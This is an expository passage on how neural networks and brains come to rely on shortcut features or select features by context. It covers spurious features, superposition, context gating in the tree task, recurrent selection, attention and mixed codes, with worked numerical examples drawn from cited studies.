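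Networks also tend to learn surroundings earlier when they are easier to learn than the object. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small network that had to learn y = −x₁x₂, where every input is +1 or −1. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is correlated with y on its own, so the network has to learn the combination. A third input, x₃, equals y except in a fraction λ of the examples. It is a spurious feature, which predicts the answer in training but has no part in the rule. The other inputs are random.

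Training goes through two main phases:

1. Both features grow in proportion to their size, but the spurious feature also receives a constant push, which is larger than that of the true feature by a factor of about √d for d inputs. The network soon answers by x₃ alone.
2. The network becomes confident on the examples where x₃ is right, so these produce almost no gradient. The counterexamples still produce some, but if they are rare enough the true feature hardly grows.

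LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where x₃ matches the answer and 0% on the rest. This holds even after as much training as the network would need to learn the combination without x₃. The spurious feature also dominated in a simulation with 100 inputs and λ at 0.1, which gives x₃ a correlation of 0.8 with the answer. With more counterexamples, several neurons acquired the true feature after about 500 steps while others kept the spurious one.

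In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the true feature always overtakes the spurious one eventually. It grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are counterexamples. The rate is 0.40 when one example in ten is a counterexample and about 29 times lower, 0.014, when one in a thousand is.

More data from the same distribution can help a network move beyond a shortcut if the data contains some counterexamples. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain this as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to describe the examples given the rule. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time, and a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Encoding the shortcut's errors takes 0.47 bits per example, so the perfect rule gives a shorter total description after about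 2,130 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples, and if it is always right, the perfect rule never gives a shorter description. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark changed features in the predicted order.

The training method also affects how much a network relies on spurious features. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, relied less on spurious features in an artificial task than networks trained with plain gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains that, unlike plain gradient descent, optimisers that equalise the components of an update do not learn the strongest components first. It cites evidence that their faster learning can come with more reliance on spurious features.

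A feature's early advantage can persist in the activations even after the network has learned the other features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of the same input and found that the activations still favoured some features after the networks had learned all of them. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training on a hard feature before an easy one narrowed the gap between them, but that learning order did not fully explain the gap.

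### Textures, backgrounds and sentence forms

The best-known case in image recognition is texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos et al. (2018) gave ResNet-50, a standard network, a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and its top answer was Indian elephant, at 63.9%. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when they trained it on pictures whose styles had been altered so that texture no longer predicted the category.

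Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later revised the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They found three faults in tests of this kind: the pictures that supplied the texture also supplied contours, the texture covered the background as well as the object, and human participants chose their answers from icons that showed shapes. They instead removed one cue at a time from 800 pictures in 16 categories and measured the remaining accuracy.

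ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but 28% when each picture was cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys local shape. Twenty human participants kept 76% on the shuffled pictures. A ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%, so much of the weakness came from older training methods.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable than the one between networks and people, because Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, while the shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. They also found that medical networks relied most on colour and that networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, so the cues a network relies on depend on the domain.

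Backgrounds can be separated from objects more cleanly. Waterbirds is a standard data set that places waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, usually the matching one. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the background's contribution to the network's output settled much faster during training than the bird's. A simplified analysis predicts this whenever

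βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀,

where α is the share of pictures with the matching background and βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the background and the bird as signals. If 95% of the backgrounds match, the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird.

Some networks represent a picture almost as the sum of its object and its background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures, then compared the vector for each picture with the sum of the vectors for its object and its background. The average cosine was about 0.9 for SigLIP 2 and 0.8 for CLIP, two networks trained to match images with captions, and between 0.63 and 0.75 for other networks. Part of this similarity could arise without any additive structure, because the vectors for natural images lie in a narrow cone. If three unrelated pictures had vectors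 of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.6, the cosine between one vector and the sum of the other two would be 0.67.

Zaazou and Thomas then averaged the vectors for each object over many random backgrounds and trained the network to produce this average whatever the background. A classifier built on the result scored over 90% on the hardest combination of bird and background, even when every background in the classifier's own training pictures matched the bird. The original networks, without any training on Waterbirds, scored about 51%. The method overcame the perfect correlation with help from the random backgrounds, which had already supplied pictures in which the background varied independently of the bird.

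Lower accuracy on unusual backgrounds is not by itself evidence that a network relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined 18 versions of CLIP and found that most failures were confusions between similar categories.

In text, the form of a sentence can act as the background. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 language models further on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a city or the genre of a book, was written with its own sequence of parts of speech. The sentences always used neutral wording that indicated only that one thing was related to another.

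Models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly when the sentence had its usual form, but only 40% to 51% when it had the form used for another kind of fact. Memorised pairs of names cannot explain the drop, because only the sentence around the pairs changed. Replacing key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", barely reduced accuracy as long as the form stayed the same. Replacing them with random words reduced accuracy to 13% to 24%, so the models did not rely on form alone.

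Shaib and colleagues gave models extra training on text in which form and subject were perfectly correlated, which they are not in ordinary text. But a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model without this extra training showed a similar pattern on an existing set of sentiment questions. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 48% when the form came from another domain.

### Correlated features in too few dimensions

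Having too few dimensions also mixes features. Suppose a layer has one dimension to store two features, cow and grass, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. The best linear solution stores their sum and reads each one back as the average of the two, for a total squared error of 0.2. Storing only the cow and estimating the grass from it gives a total error of 0.36. Sharing the dimension is better on average, but the layer then represents a cow on a beach as cow and grass, each at half the cow's true value.

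Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) require that the features' directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature to a given accuracy. A neuron that responds to several features is not sufficient evidence of superposition, because this also happens when the features' directions are perpendicular, with no overlap, but rotated away from the neurons' axes.

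When features are rare and unrelated, a decoder can remove most of the interference between them. For example, a single number h = f₁ − f₂ can store two features if the decoder reads a positive h as the first and a negative h as the second. If each feature equals 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise, the decoder fails only when both occur together, and it leaves about 1% of each feature's variance unexplained, whereas a linear decoder would leave at least half.

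Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that correlated features allow a different arrangement. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. The reconstruction of word i is

ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ),

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is a constant and the sum runs over all other words. ReLU replaces negative values by zero. The sum is the interference. It is noise if the words are unrelated, but if words that occur together have overlapping directions, it becomes evidence. "December" in a passage then helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

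The network relied on surrounding words to reconstruct some words. It explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames when given a passage, but almost none when given any of these words alone. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. They could also push the network towards reconstructing the word where it was absent, but a negative constant and the ReLU suppressed such errors.

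This sharing was strongest in small layers and in networks trained with weight decay. Recovering every word separately needs a direction of length about 1 for each word, so the total squared weight is close to the number of words, while exploiting the correlations needs a total of only about the number of dimensions. In larger layers, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped. Prieto and colleagues note that the interference matches the signal less well when new data have different correlations.

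Some structure of this kind arises without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction of one US city from another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network had no correlations between cities to exploit. But it needed their coordinates for the task, and its learned vectors contained a map of the country. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggest continuity as one sign of a feature with several dimensions. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days are more likely to form one such feature than seven separate features that occur together.

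Correlated inputs also make separately trained networks more alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment with ten networks for each type of input, each storing 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The researchers computed the cosine between every pair of class directions in each network, then correlated these cosines across networks. The average correlation between networks was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.80 for inputs with correlations across all classes. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that their features are context-free, since networks trained on the same images of cows in meadows could all merge cows with grass in the same way.

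## How a network learns to select features by context

A network that recognises cows should ignore the background, because the background doesn't change whether an animal is a cow. In other tasks, the surroundings determine which feature matters. Suppose people have to decide whether to plant a tree, and only its leafiness determines whether it will grow in garden A, while only its branchiness, the density of its branches, matters in garden B. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* points out that it is common for the right response to depend on the surroundings. For example, a bear walks on land and swims in water, so its surroundings are a good clue to what it should do.

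A tree's leafiness l and branchiness b each range from −1 to 1. The correct rule is to plant the tree in garden A when l is positive and in garden B when b is positive. No weighted sum of l, b and a context signal can reproduce both rules, because l has the same weight in both gardens. One compromise is to plant whenever l + b is positive. With five levels of each property there are 25 trees, and in each garden the relevant property is nonzero for 20 of them. The compromise is right for 14 of these, wrong for 2 and undecided for the 4 where l + b is zero.

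A rectified unit can do better. It outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose it receives l plus a context signal of +2 in garden A and −2 in garden B. In A the total lies between 1 and 3, so the unit outputs l + 2. In B the total lies between −3 and −1, so the output is zero whatever the tree looks like. A second unit receives b with the opposite context signals. A readout that adds the two outputs and subtracts 2 then gives l in A and b in B. For a tree with l = 0.5 and b = −0.8, the values are:

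| Garden | Leafiness unit | Branchiness unit | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5, plant |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | −0.8, don't plant |

This is gating, because context only decides which property gets through, while the readout and the weights that carry leafiness and branchiness are the same in both gardens. A decoder would recover leafiness from the unit's input in both gardens but from its output only in A, so whether leafiness is context-free here depends on where it is measured.

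### Lazy and rich learning

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) investigated whether gradient descent produces such gates by itself. They replaced the trees with images of a blurred spot, whose horizontal position mattered in one context and whose vertical position mattered in the other. Their network had 25 inputs for the image, two for the context, 100 rectified hidden units and one output. It learned to predict the reward from examples of both contexts, presented in random order.

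The network always learned the task, but how it did so depended on the size of its initial random weights. When these were large, the hidden layer already contained enough random combinations of the inputs to solve the task, and its incoming weights hardly changed ("lazy" learning). When they were small, the hidden layer had to develop its own features ("rich" learning).

| | Lazy (initial scale 3) | Rich (initial scale 0.01) |
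|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | up to ten times faster | slower |
| Components holding 95% of hidden-layer variance | 9 | 6 |
| Components needed for full accuracy | 8 | 3 |
| Tolerance of noise in the input | lower | higher |
| Positions represented in each context | both | mainly the relevant one |

In the rich network, horizontal position in one context and vertical position in the other lay along perpendicular directions. Flesch and colleagues call this an orthogonal code, although the two directions represent different features. In the sense used for decoders, the reward has the orthogonal code, because the direction that represents a good outcome in one context is perpendicular to the one that represents it in the other. Adding weight decay to a network with large initial weights produced the same code, so small initial weights are not essential.

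The rich network had learned to gate its hidden units by context. The weights from the two context inputs to a hidden unit tended to become anti-correlated, one positive and the other negative, and up to about 60% of the units responded in only one context. When Flesch and colleagues silenced these single-context units, accuracy fell to about 70%, roughly what a single compromise rule achieves. Silencing the units that responded in both contexts did not reduce accuracy. A unit's type seemed to depend on its initial context weights, because units that happened to start with strong positive weights from both contexts stayed active in both.

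Some properties of a trained network are less informative. Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and Latham, in *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, analysed a similar circuit in which switching context reversed each stimulus's category. Gradient descent always made the hidden neurons selective for category and context. But whether the responses to the two categories were positively or negatively correlated depended on details such as the learning rates and the neurons' response curves.

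### Brain activity during the tree task

In the same study, Flesch and colleagues looked for the rich code in people. On each trial, the 32 participants saw a tree and chose whether to plant it in the garden indicated by a blue or orange frame. Planting earned between −50 and +50 points, and declining earned nothing. No tree image appeared twice, and participants were not told which properties mattered. Most of their training was 900 trials with the gardens in separate blocks. The next day they completed 600 trials in a brain scanner, with the gardens mixed and no feedback.

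Accuracy rose from 64% before the main training to 88% in the scanner. The improvement came mostly from better category boundaries. The line separating the trees people planted from those they declined was, on average, 27 degrees from the correct angle before training and 7 degrees afterwards.

The researchers measured how much the pattern of brain activity differed between each pair of tree-garden combinations. They compared these differences with those that several possible codes would produce. The table gives the t-statistics for three of the codes. A value near zero or below means the code explained nothing.

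| Brain area | Both properties in both gardens | Relevant property only, on perpendicular axes | Worth planting, on parallel axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 3.46 | 1.76 | −0.75 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.60 | 8.18 | −1.31 |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 1.31 | 7.77 | −1.41 |
| Mid-cingulate cortex | 1.08 | 7.17 | −1.88 |

Activity in early visual cortex best fitted a fourth code, which represented only branchiness (4.74). The other three areas matched the rich network. Participants whose brain activity fitted the perpendicular code more closely also had more accurate category boundaries, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.38.

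Flesch and colleagues tested this more directly by training a decoder to read the relevant property in one garden and then applying it to the other garden, where that property was irrelevant. The decoder succeeded in early visual cortex but not reliably elsewhere. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the result (p = 0.03) was significant before correction for testing four areas, but not after. This area therefore probably still represents the irrelevant property, but more weakly than the relevant one.

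The experiment's design may explain the lack of a parallel code. The button that meant "plant" changed at random from trial to trial, so converting both properties into a common signal for action had little benefit. In a deeper network trained on the tree images themselves, the early layers represented both properties, the middle layers used perpendicular axes and the last layers used parallel ones.

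### Learning the gate with Oja's rule

In these simulations the network trained on both contexts at once. Networks trained by gradient descent do much worse when they learn one context after the other, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. In an earlier experiment with the tree task, by contrast, people who trained on the gardens in separate blocks did better on a mixed test than those who trained on a random mixture.

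In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) built a model to explain the difference. They first trained an ordinary network on the blurred spots. After mixed training, it made no errors, and 20% of its hidden units were task-selective (they responded to the relevant position in one context). After blocked training, it applied the second rule in both contexts and had no task-selective units. The context signal never changes within a block, so the network can learn each rule without using the signal.

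A gate would prevent the forgetting. Gradient descent changes a rectified unit's incoming weights only when the unit is active, and it changes the unit's weight to the readout in proportion to the unit's output. If the units for garden A are silent in garden B, none of their weights change while the network learns the second rule. Flesch and colleagues confirmed this with context weights that they set by hand and kept fixed, at +1 and −1 for half the units and at −1 and +1 for the rest. The network then learned the second rule without losing the first.

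To let the network learn the gate, they followed every gradient step with a step of Oja's rule on the weights from the context inputs to each hidden unit:

Δw = η y (c − y w).

Here w is the unit's pair of context weights, y is its total input before rectification and c is the context signal. The signal is centred, so it is (0.5, −0.5) in garden A and (−0.5, 0.5) in garden B.

If we ignore the images, the covariance matrix of this signal has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). Its top eigenvector is (0.71, −0.71), with an eigenvalue of 0.5, and the other eigenvalue is zero. Oja's rule converges to the top eigenvector or its negative, so every unit ends up with one positive and one negative context weight. A unit that starts more active in A becomes an A unit, and the others become B units.

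One objection is that the centred signal gives away too much. In garden A it already contains a value for garden B, which the learner has not yet encountered. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of the same paper, avoided this by using the signal (1, 0) throughout the first block and centring it only from the second block on. Suppose a unit leaves the first block with the weights (1, 0). At the first trial in garden B:

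1. The signal is (−0.5, 0.5), so without any contribution from the image the unit's total input y is −0.5 and the unit is silent.
2. The term in brackets, c − y w, is (−0.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × (1, 0), which equals (0, 0.5).
3. Multiplying by ηy gives a change of (0, −0.25η).

The weight from A stays as it was and the weight from B becomes negative, which keeps the unit silent in B.

With these extra steps, accuracy on the first rule stayed at its maximum after training on the second. The hidden layer developed the same perpendicular code that ordinary training had produced from mixed examples.

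### Why mixed training is harder for people

The Hebbian steps explain how a learner can manage blocked training, but not why people find mixed training harder. To explain the difficulty, Flesch and colleagues made the context signal "sluggish" by replacing it with a running average of the present and past signals, much like the trace in Földiák's rule. If the past has a weight of 0.5, the first tree in garden B after a long stay in garden A comes with a signal that is half A and half B, and the second with a signal that is a quarter A. In blocked training this affects only a few trials after the switch, but in mixed training the signal is blurred most of the time. The more sluggish the signal, the closer the network came to using one compromise rule for both gardens.

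The full model then trained on 200 trials per context, the same number as the human participants. After blocked training, 41.3% of its hidden units were task-selective, whereas after mixed training, 99.4% were task-agnostic. Like people, the model was less accurate after mixed training, and its category boundaries were further from the correct angles.

The match is incomplete, because the model's rate of random errors differed between the two kinds of training and people's did not. The match is also partly a result of tuning. According to the preprint, the researchers chose the sluggishness and the decision noise level to fit the human choices, and they set the learning rates separately for each kind of training. The Hebbian rate was about eight times higher for blocked than for mixed training. The comparison shows that this mechanism can produce the human pattern, but a learner with a single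 set of rates might not reproduce it.

The model also depends on favourable conditions. It has two contexts, and a dedicated pair of inputs indicates which one applies. It forgot more of the first rule when the blocks were longer, though it still did better than the ordinary network when they were twice the original length. The gradient and Hebbian learning rates needed careful balancing.

The most important condition is that context accounts for more variance than anything else in the input. If Oja's rule acts on all of a unit's inputs, it finds their first principal component, which is useful for gating only if it is the context. Applying the rule only to the context weights reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the image adds variance v to the unit's total input, independently of context, the rule's decay term grows with v. Without the gradient steps, the squared length of the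 context weights then settles at 1 − 2v, so their length is 0.6 at v = 0.32, and they shrink to zero when v is 0.5 or more.

With actual tree images, context was no longer the largest source of variance unless the researchers multiplied its signal by a large number, and even then training was unstable. Applying the Hebbian steps only to the context weights solved this in a network with two hidden layers.

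Using separate units for each context also prevents a network from applying what it learns in one context to another. This does no harm in the tree task, where leafiness is irrelevant to one rule and branchiness to the other, but related tasks could benefit from shared features. Flesch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which gating alone could not prevent forgetting as the number of tasks grew. Gating worked when combined with a method that protected important weights from change.

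### Selection by recurrent dynamics

A network can also encode an irrelevant feature and exclude it from the decision at a later stage. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, recorded from macaques that watched moving coloured dots. Depending on the context, the animals had to report either the main direction of movement or the main colour. According to the summary in *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics*, prefrontal neurons responded to both properties, but only information about the relevant one accumulated over time and contributed to the decision.

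A recurrent network with two units, whose activity feeds back into it at every step, shows how this can work. The first unit holds the evidence for a choice and keeps its value. The second receives information about motion, loses half its activity at each step and adds k times its activity to the first unit. A pulse of motion sets the two activities to (0, 1).

| Step | Motion context, k = 0.5 | Colour context, k = 0 |
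|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0.88, 0.13) | (0, 0.13) |
| Eventually | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The pulse arrives at full strength in both contexts, but it affects the choice only in the motion context. A context signal can change k by moving the units to a steeper or flatter part of their response curves. The readout stays the same, as in the recurrent networks of *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017).

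The final effect of a pulse i on the choice is the dot product s·i, where s is the selection vector. In this example s is (1, 2k). Context can change either factor. Writing Δ for the difference between the two contexts and a bar for their average, the change in the effect is

Δi·s̄ + ī·Δs.

The first term is input modulation, in which context changes the input. The second is a change in the recurrent dynamics, as in the table. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* notes that a large difference in the input affects decisions only if it is aligned with s̄. A weaker neural response to an irrelevant feature therefore does not by itself show that the network ignores the feature through input modulation. According to *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, the simplest recurrent networks,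 whose connections follow a single pattern, can use only input modulation.

### Which scheme brains use

At first the macaque recordings seemed to support both accounts. The 2022 study of the tree task reanalysed them and reported that the irrelevant property was compressed, as in the human scans. The two groups then examined the disagreement together. Their joint note, *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023), concluded that the irrelevant inputs were probably largely uncompressed.

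The problem was a correlation between motion and eye movements. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets, and in the motion context the correct response to leftward motion was always to look left. A neuron that responds only before leftward eye movements, and carries no information about motion, would therefore distinguish leftward from rightward motion on every correct trial in that context. In the colour context, the correct eye movement depends on where the target of the correct colour is, which is unrelated to the motion, so the neuron's average response would be the same for both directions of motion. The analysis would find a motion signal that disappears when motion is irrelevant, even though the neuron never carried one. Many neurons in the recorded area do respond before eye movements. Flesch and colleagues also report that simulations with uncompressed inputs reproduced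 the apparent compression. The human result does not have this problem because the buttons changed at random.

Other studies differ on whether the prefrontal cortex encodes irrelevant sensory information. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found both relevant and irrelevant information there. But *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* reports recordings in which the medial prefrontal cortex encoded only the relevant stimulus. That study used error trials to separate the relevant stimulus from the animal's choice, so the apparent encoding of the stimulus is unlikely to be encoding of the choice.

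Whether a study finds that irrelevant stimuli are suppressed also depends on its method of analysis. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* reports that trained recurrent networks inhibit responses to irrelevant stimuli. It notes that the evidence against such suppression came from methods that assign each task variable its own dimension and do not let the variables interact. The amount of training may also matter. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* reports that, as primates learned, the code in their prefrontal cortex became more minimal and irrelevant stimuli were increasingly suppressed.

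Neither Mante's recordings nor the data in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* fit the strongest form of gating, in which irrelevant evidence never reaches the areas that make the decision. The data in the second paper are compatible with some input modulation, however. That paper describes the question as still under debate and cites several studies on each side. Brains may combine the two mechanisms, since both terms in the formula can contribute at once.

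### Inferring the context without a cue

In all these tasks, a frame, a picture or a dedicated input indicated the context. Outside the laboratory, a learner often has to work it out. Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026), in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*, showed people a stream of 1,600 pictures of objects, arranged in pairs. The pairings changed every 50 pairs, so that object X was followed by Y in one context and by Z in the other. The participants did not know about the pairs or the contexts. Their only task was to report whether each object had a "×" or a "+" on it.

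Afterwards participants saw three pairs from one context and then the first object of another pair, and chose which of two objects should come next. In the hardest trials, the wrong option was the first object's partner in the other context, so the right choice depended on the context. One group of 50 people, who could infer the context only from the three preceding pairs, performed above chance on these trials in both contexts. A second group of 50, who also saw a black or white border that indicated the context, did about equally well. An analysis of all context-dependent trials gave a 96.5% probability that the difference between the groups was under five percentage points. Peck and colleagues acknowledge that the border may have been too subtle to help.

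They also trained recurrent networks to predict the next object from the same amount of experience, without a context input. These networks used gated recurrent units, whose new activity is a mixture:

z × old activity + (1 − z) × proposed activity.

The network computes the gate z, a number between 0 and 1, from the current object and its own earlier activity. When z is close to 1, information about earlier pairs persists and can influence the next prediction.

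Peck and colleagues tried eight initial weight scales, and only 0.6 gave above-chance results on the hardest trials in both contexts. Networks with small initial weights usually chose the partner from the most recent context, while networks with large initial weights performed near chance in both. In the successful networks, the same object evoked clearly different patterns across the hidden layer in the two contexts, and these networks adapted faster after a context switch.

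This differs from the tree task, where the smallest initial weights gave the best code. The difference may be because learning from small weights is slow and there were only 1,600 objects, or because the network for the tree task received the context as an input and did not have to infer it. The success at 0.6 is only modest evidence about people, since Peck and colleagues chose this setting from eight for its resemblance to human performance.

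### Attention as selection

Transformers select features by context more flexibly. In an attention layer, each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network computes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can draw on, normally itself and those before it. The network scales these dot products, raises e to the power of each and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted sum of the values, so each weight acts as a gate on a value, set by how well the query matches the key.

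The tree task can be written as text that names the garden, gives the leafiness and the branchiness and then asks whether to plant. Let the tokens for the two properties have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values 0.5 and −0.8. Suppose the final token's query is (4, 0) in garden A and (0, 4) in garden B, with the scaling already included. Ignoring all other tokens, the results are:

| Garden | Weight on leafiness | Weight on branchiness | Output |
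|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.78 |

The values are the same in both gardens, as the inputs to the rectified units were. But attention multiplies each value by a weight that never reaches zero, so a little of the irrelevant property always gets through. Attention also doesn't need a separate set of units for each context, because the query can differ for every text. However, the query must already contain information about which garden applies, so an earlier layer has to bring that information to the final token. Attention doesn't have to be selective, either. In the simplest network that learned a direction for true statements, it took a plain average of the tokens.

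Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues measured month names in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, and found that "May" fits in among the other months once the prompt makes its meaning clear. Only attention passes information between tokens in a transformer, so the other words must affect "May" through attention. The measurements do not show which attention weights are responsible, or whether the network suppresses the verb's features or adds the month's.

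## Why some codes must mix a feature with its context

Gating and attention both combine a feature with its context before the final readout. Some tasks require a network to do this. Suppose it has to press a button for a circle but not a square in context A, and for a square but not a circle in context B. Neuroscientists call the code for a feature abstract when a decoder trained in some contexts also works in others. In a completely abstract code, object and context have separate axes, so the representation is r = (s, c), where s is +1 for the circle and −1 for the square, and c is +1 in A and −1 in B. Changing the square to a circle then changes r by (2, 0) in both contexts.

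A linear readout computes w₁s + w₂c + b, where b sets the threshold, and the network presses the button when the result is positive. The task requires:

- w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 for the circle in A;
- −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 for the square in B;
- −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the square in A;
- w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 for the circle in B.

Adding the first two lines gives 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives 2b < 0, so no choice of weights works. The best linear readout is right in three of the four cases. The answer depends only on whether s and c agree, a pattern called exclusive-or.

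### Adding an axis for the product

The task becomes possible if the code has a third axis for the product of object and context:

r = (s, c, k s c),

where k is the strength of the product. A readout of the third axis alone now has the correct sign in all four cases, however small k is. This is a mixed code, because it contains the combination of object and context as well as each one alone. A network can build it without multiplying anything. A rectified unit with the total input s + c outputs 2 for the circle in A and 0 in the other three cases, which is the same as ½(1 + s + c + sc). One such unit therefore contributes as much of the product as of the object.

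The product axis makes the code for the object less parallel. The step from square to circle is now (2, 0, 2k) in A and (2, 0, −2k) in B, and the cosine between these steps is

(1 − k²)/(1 + k²).

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive the same formula for a broad class of two-feature codes. In the word-embedding model of Korchinski and colleagues, the interaction of gender and royalty lowers the cosine between the gender steps in the same way.

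The table compares different values of k. "Transfer" is the accuracy of an object decoder trained in A and tested in B. "Reversal" is the accuracy of a readout of the product axis. The noise is Gaussian and independent on each axis, with the standard deviation given.

| k | Cosine | Transfer, noise 0.5 | Reversal, noise 0.5 | Transfer, noise 0.25 | Reversal, noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
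| 0 | 1 | 98% | 50% | over 99% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 97% | 69% | over 99% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 91% | 84% | over 99% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 76% | 93% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 98% | 50% | over 99% |

With the larger noise, improving reversal reduces transfer somewhat. With the smaller noise, a product axis half as strong as the object axis is enough for both reversal and transfer. Averaging over four copies of the code with equal, independent noise would halve the noise, so a large population of neurons may be able to mix features with little loss of transfer.

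### Monkeys with a hidden context

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neural activity in two monkeys during a task with this structure. A monkey held down a button and viewed one of four familiar images, then had to release the button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a liquid reward for two of the images, but only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the context switched without warning, which reversed the correct action for all four images and changed the reward for two of them.

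On the first trial after a switch, the monkeys did worse than chance because they followed the old rule. After experiencing a changed rule for one image, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context. They had evidently learned that the rules change together.

The recordings covered 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, which the study also counts as prefrontal. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. Three of the divisions correspond to the context, the value of the outcome (reward or no reward) and the action. For every division, Bernardi and colleagues measured ordinary decoding accuracy and CCGP, the accuracy of a decoder on conditions excluded from its training. They also computed a parallelism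 score, as follows:

1. Pair each condition in one group with a condition in the other.
2. Subtract the average activity in one member of each pair from that in the other, which gives four vectors.
3. Average the cosines of the six angles between these vectors.
4. Repeat this for all 24 possible pairings and keep the highest average.

For the code with circles and squares, the score for the object at k = 0.5 is 0.6. Computing the score requires no decoder, but the score ignores noise and the lengths of the vectors. If two conditions lie very close together, a decoder may fail to separate them even though the vector between them is parallel to the others. Keeping the highest average also raises the score for random codes, so Bernardi and colleagues compared the score with scores from shuffled data.

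The analysis covered two 900-millisecond periods. The first ended 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, before visual responses reach these areas, so the activity reflected the previous trial. The second began then and reflected the current trial. The table shows which areas had an abstract code for each variable.

| Variable | Before the response to the image | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | all three | hippocampus; very weakly in anterior cingulate |
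| Value | all three | all three |
| Action | both prefrontal areas | all three |

Ordinary decoding would not have revealed these differences. In the anterior cingulate cortex, CCGP for context was about 0.8 in the first period. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary decoder decoded the context with about 0.9 accuracy in the second period, but CCGP was at chance. The previous action could also be decoded from the hippocampus, although the code for it was not abstract.

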